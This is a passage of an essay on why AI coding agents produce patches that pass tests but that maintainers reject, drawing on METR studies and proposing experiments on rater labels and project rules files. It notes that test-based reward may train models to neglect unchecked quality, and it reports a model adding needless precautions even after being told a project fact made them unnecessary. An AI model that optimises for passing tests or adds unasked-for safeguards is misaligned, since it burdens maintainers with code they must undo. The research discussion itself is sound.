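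In METR's 2026 study, GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Anthropic models, even though all five models worked on the same kind of problems and the same maintainers reviewed their code. Missing context and poor prompts might explain why every model lost points, but they don't easily explain that difference, unless the shared setup happened to suit some models better. How the companies trained their models probably matters, but it is hard to tell which part of the training is responsible, because the companies differ in their training code, raters, tests and written rules, and publish little about any of them.

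Test-based reward could explain many of the faults in METR's 2025 study, since documentation and formatting don't affect whether tests pass. METR raised this possibility and suggested that AI judges might reward quality if they could assess it well enough. But test-based reward doesn't explain why a model adds code that earns nothing from the tests, such as the three type checks in the text-cutting function. Raters who like code that looks careful could have encouraged those checks, and so could much public code. The agent may also have copied them from neighbouring functions in the library.

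NVIDIA's comparison of reward models trained on different sets of labels comes closer to isolating preferences, but the sets differed in their questions as well as their raters. In that comparison, Wang and colleagues tested whether the reward models picked correct answers, not whether the resulting code was maintainable. The study that trained models to prefer less complex programs shows that preference pairs can change a model's style a great deal, but a formula, rather than people, chose the preferred program in each pair.

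### Writing down a project's norms

Prompts and missing context are easier to investigate, because nobody has to retrain a model. Many projects now include an instruction file, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which a coding agent reads before it starts work. Maintainers can use it to state norms that no rater elsewhere could know. For the server, it might contain:

```text
Every installation must set `port`. If it is missing, stop with an error.
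Catch an exception only if the code can do something useful about it.
Write a comment only to give a reason that the code can't show.
```

The first line decides between versions A and B for this project, whatever the average rater prefers. The other two lines are open to interpretation, since an agent could argue that returning 8080 is useful.

METR thinks better prompts could probably solve many of the quality problems its maintainers found, but its earlier study gives reason for caution. The prompt in that study told the agent to run any formatting checks the project had and to search the project for relevant context. Even so, 11 of the 15 attempts contained formatting or typing errors, and the agent overlooked the existing function for counting characters. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions much better.

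Newer models can still fail to act on what they know about a project. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 often took a precaution even after being told a fact about the project that made it unnecessary. Maintainers who write "every installation sets a port" may therefore still get a fallback for a missing port. They would do better to also state what the code should do when the port is missing.

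If a team hasn't agreed on its rules, a rules file also turns the taste of whoever writes it into the rule for every later change. The maintainers who rejected nearly a third of their own projects' merged patches might have trouble agreeing on what the file should say. For mechanical rules, such as a ban on catching every exception, an automatic check that blocks the change will be more reliable than a request. The file is most useful for rules that depend on a fact about the project.

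METR's method could be used to measure how much such files help. The same agent would attempt the same problems with and without the file, and maintainers would decide which patches to merge without knowing which ones were written with it. If the file closed most of the gap between the share of patches that pass the tests and the share maintainers would merge, the models could already write acceptable code and mainly lacked knowledge of the project. If maintainers kept rejecting patches for the same reasons, training would more likely be the cause.

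### Changing only the labels

To find out how much the raters contribute, researchers would have to change their choices and nothing else. The four-way comparison proposed for error handling would show whether preferences or tests produce a habit, but not whether different raters would have produced a different one. For that, researchers could collect one set of program pairs and label it three times:

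- hurried raters choose after a quick read;
- maintainers choose after working with both programs;
- a coin decides.

Researchers would then train copies of the same starting model on each set of labels, with the same method and the same number of steps. The copies trained on coin-flip labels would show what the extra training does by itself. Researchers would need several copies for each set, because two training runs can differ by chance. They would then give every copy the same tasks, prompts and project files.

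The maintainers who supplied the labels shouldn't judge the results, since they might just recognise their own taste. New developers could extend the programs, as in Borg and colleagues' experiment, while the researchers recorded how long the work took and how many faults it introduced. If code from the copies trained on maintainers' choices was quicker and safer to change than code from those trained on hurried choices, the choice of raters would matter for maintenance. If all three groups did equally well, companies should look for the cause elsewhere.

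One change might not reveal a difference. Agents increasingly work on code that an earlier session of the same agent wrote, so a bad decision can spread. Suppose the first request produces version B of the port function. An agent that later has to read a host name from the same file may imitate `read_port` and hide a missing host in the same way. After ten such settings, anyone who wants the server to stop on a bad configuration must rewrite ten functions and the tests that expect the fallbacks. The experiment should therefore give each model a series of requests that build on its own earlier code, and bring in the human developers at the end.

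The main obstacle is the number of people. Borg and colleagues had completion times from 72 developers, and their estimate of the difference was uncertain by about 64 minutes either way. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so narrowing it to 20 minutes would take

$$72 \times \left(\frac{64}{20}\right)^2 \approx 740$$

developers for a comparison between just two groups. If two-thirds dropped out again, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,200. They could manage with fewer by having each developer extend code from both groups, which cancels out much of the difference between fast and slow programmers. They could also use coding agents as the later developers and keep people for a smaller check, although an agent may find it easier than a person does to work through a program full of needless code.
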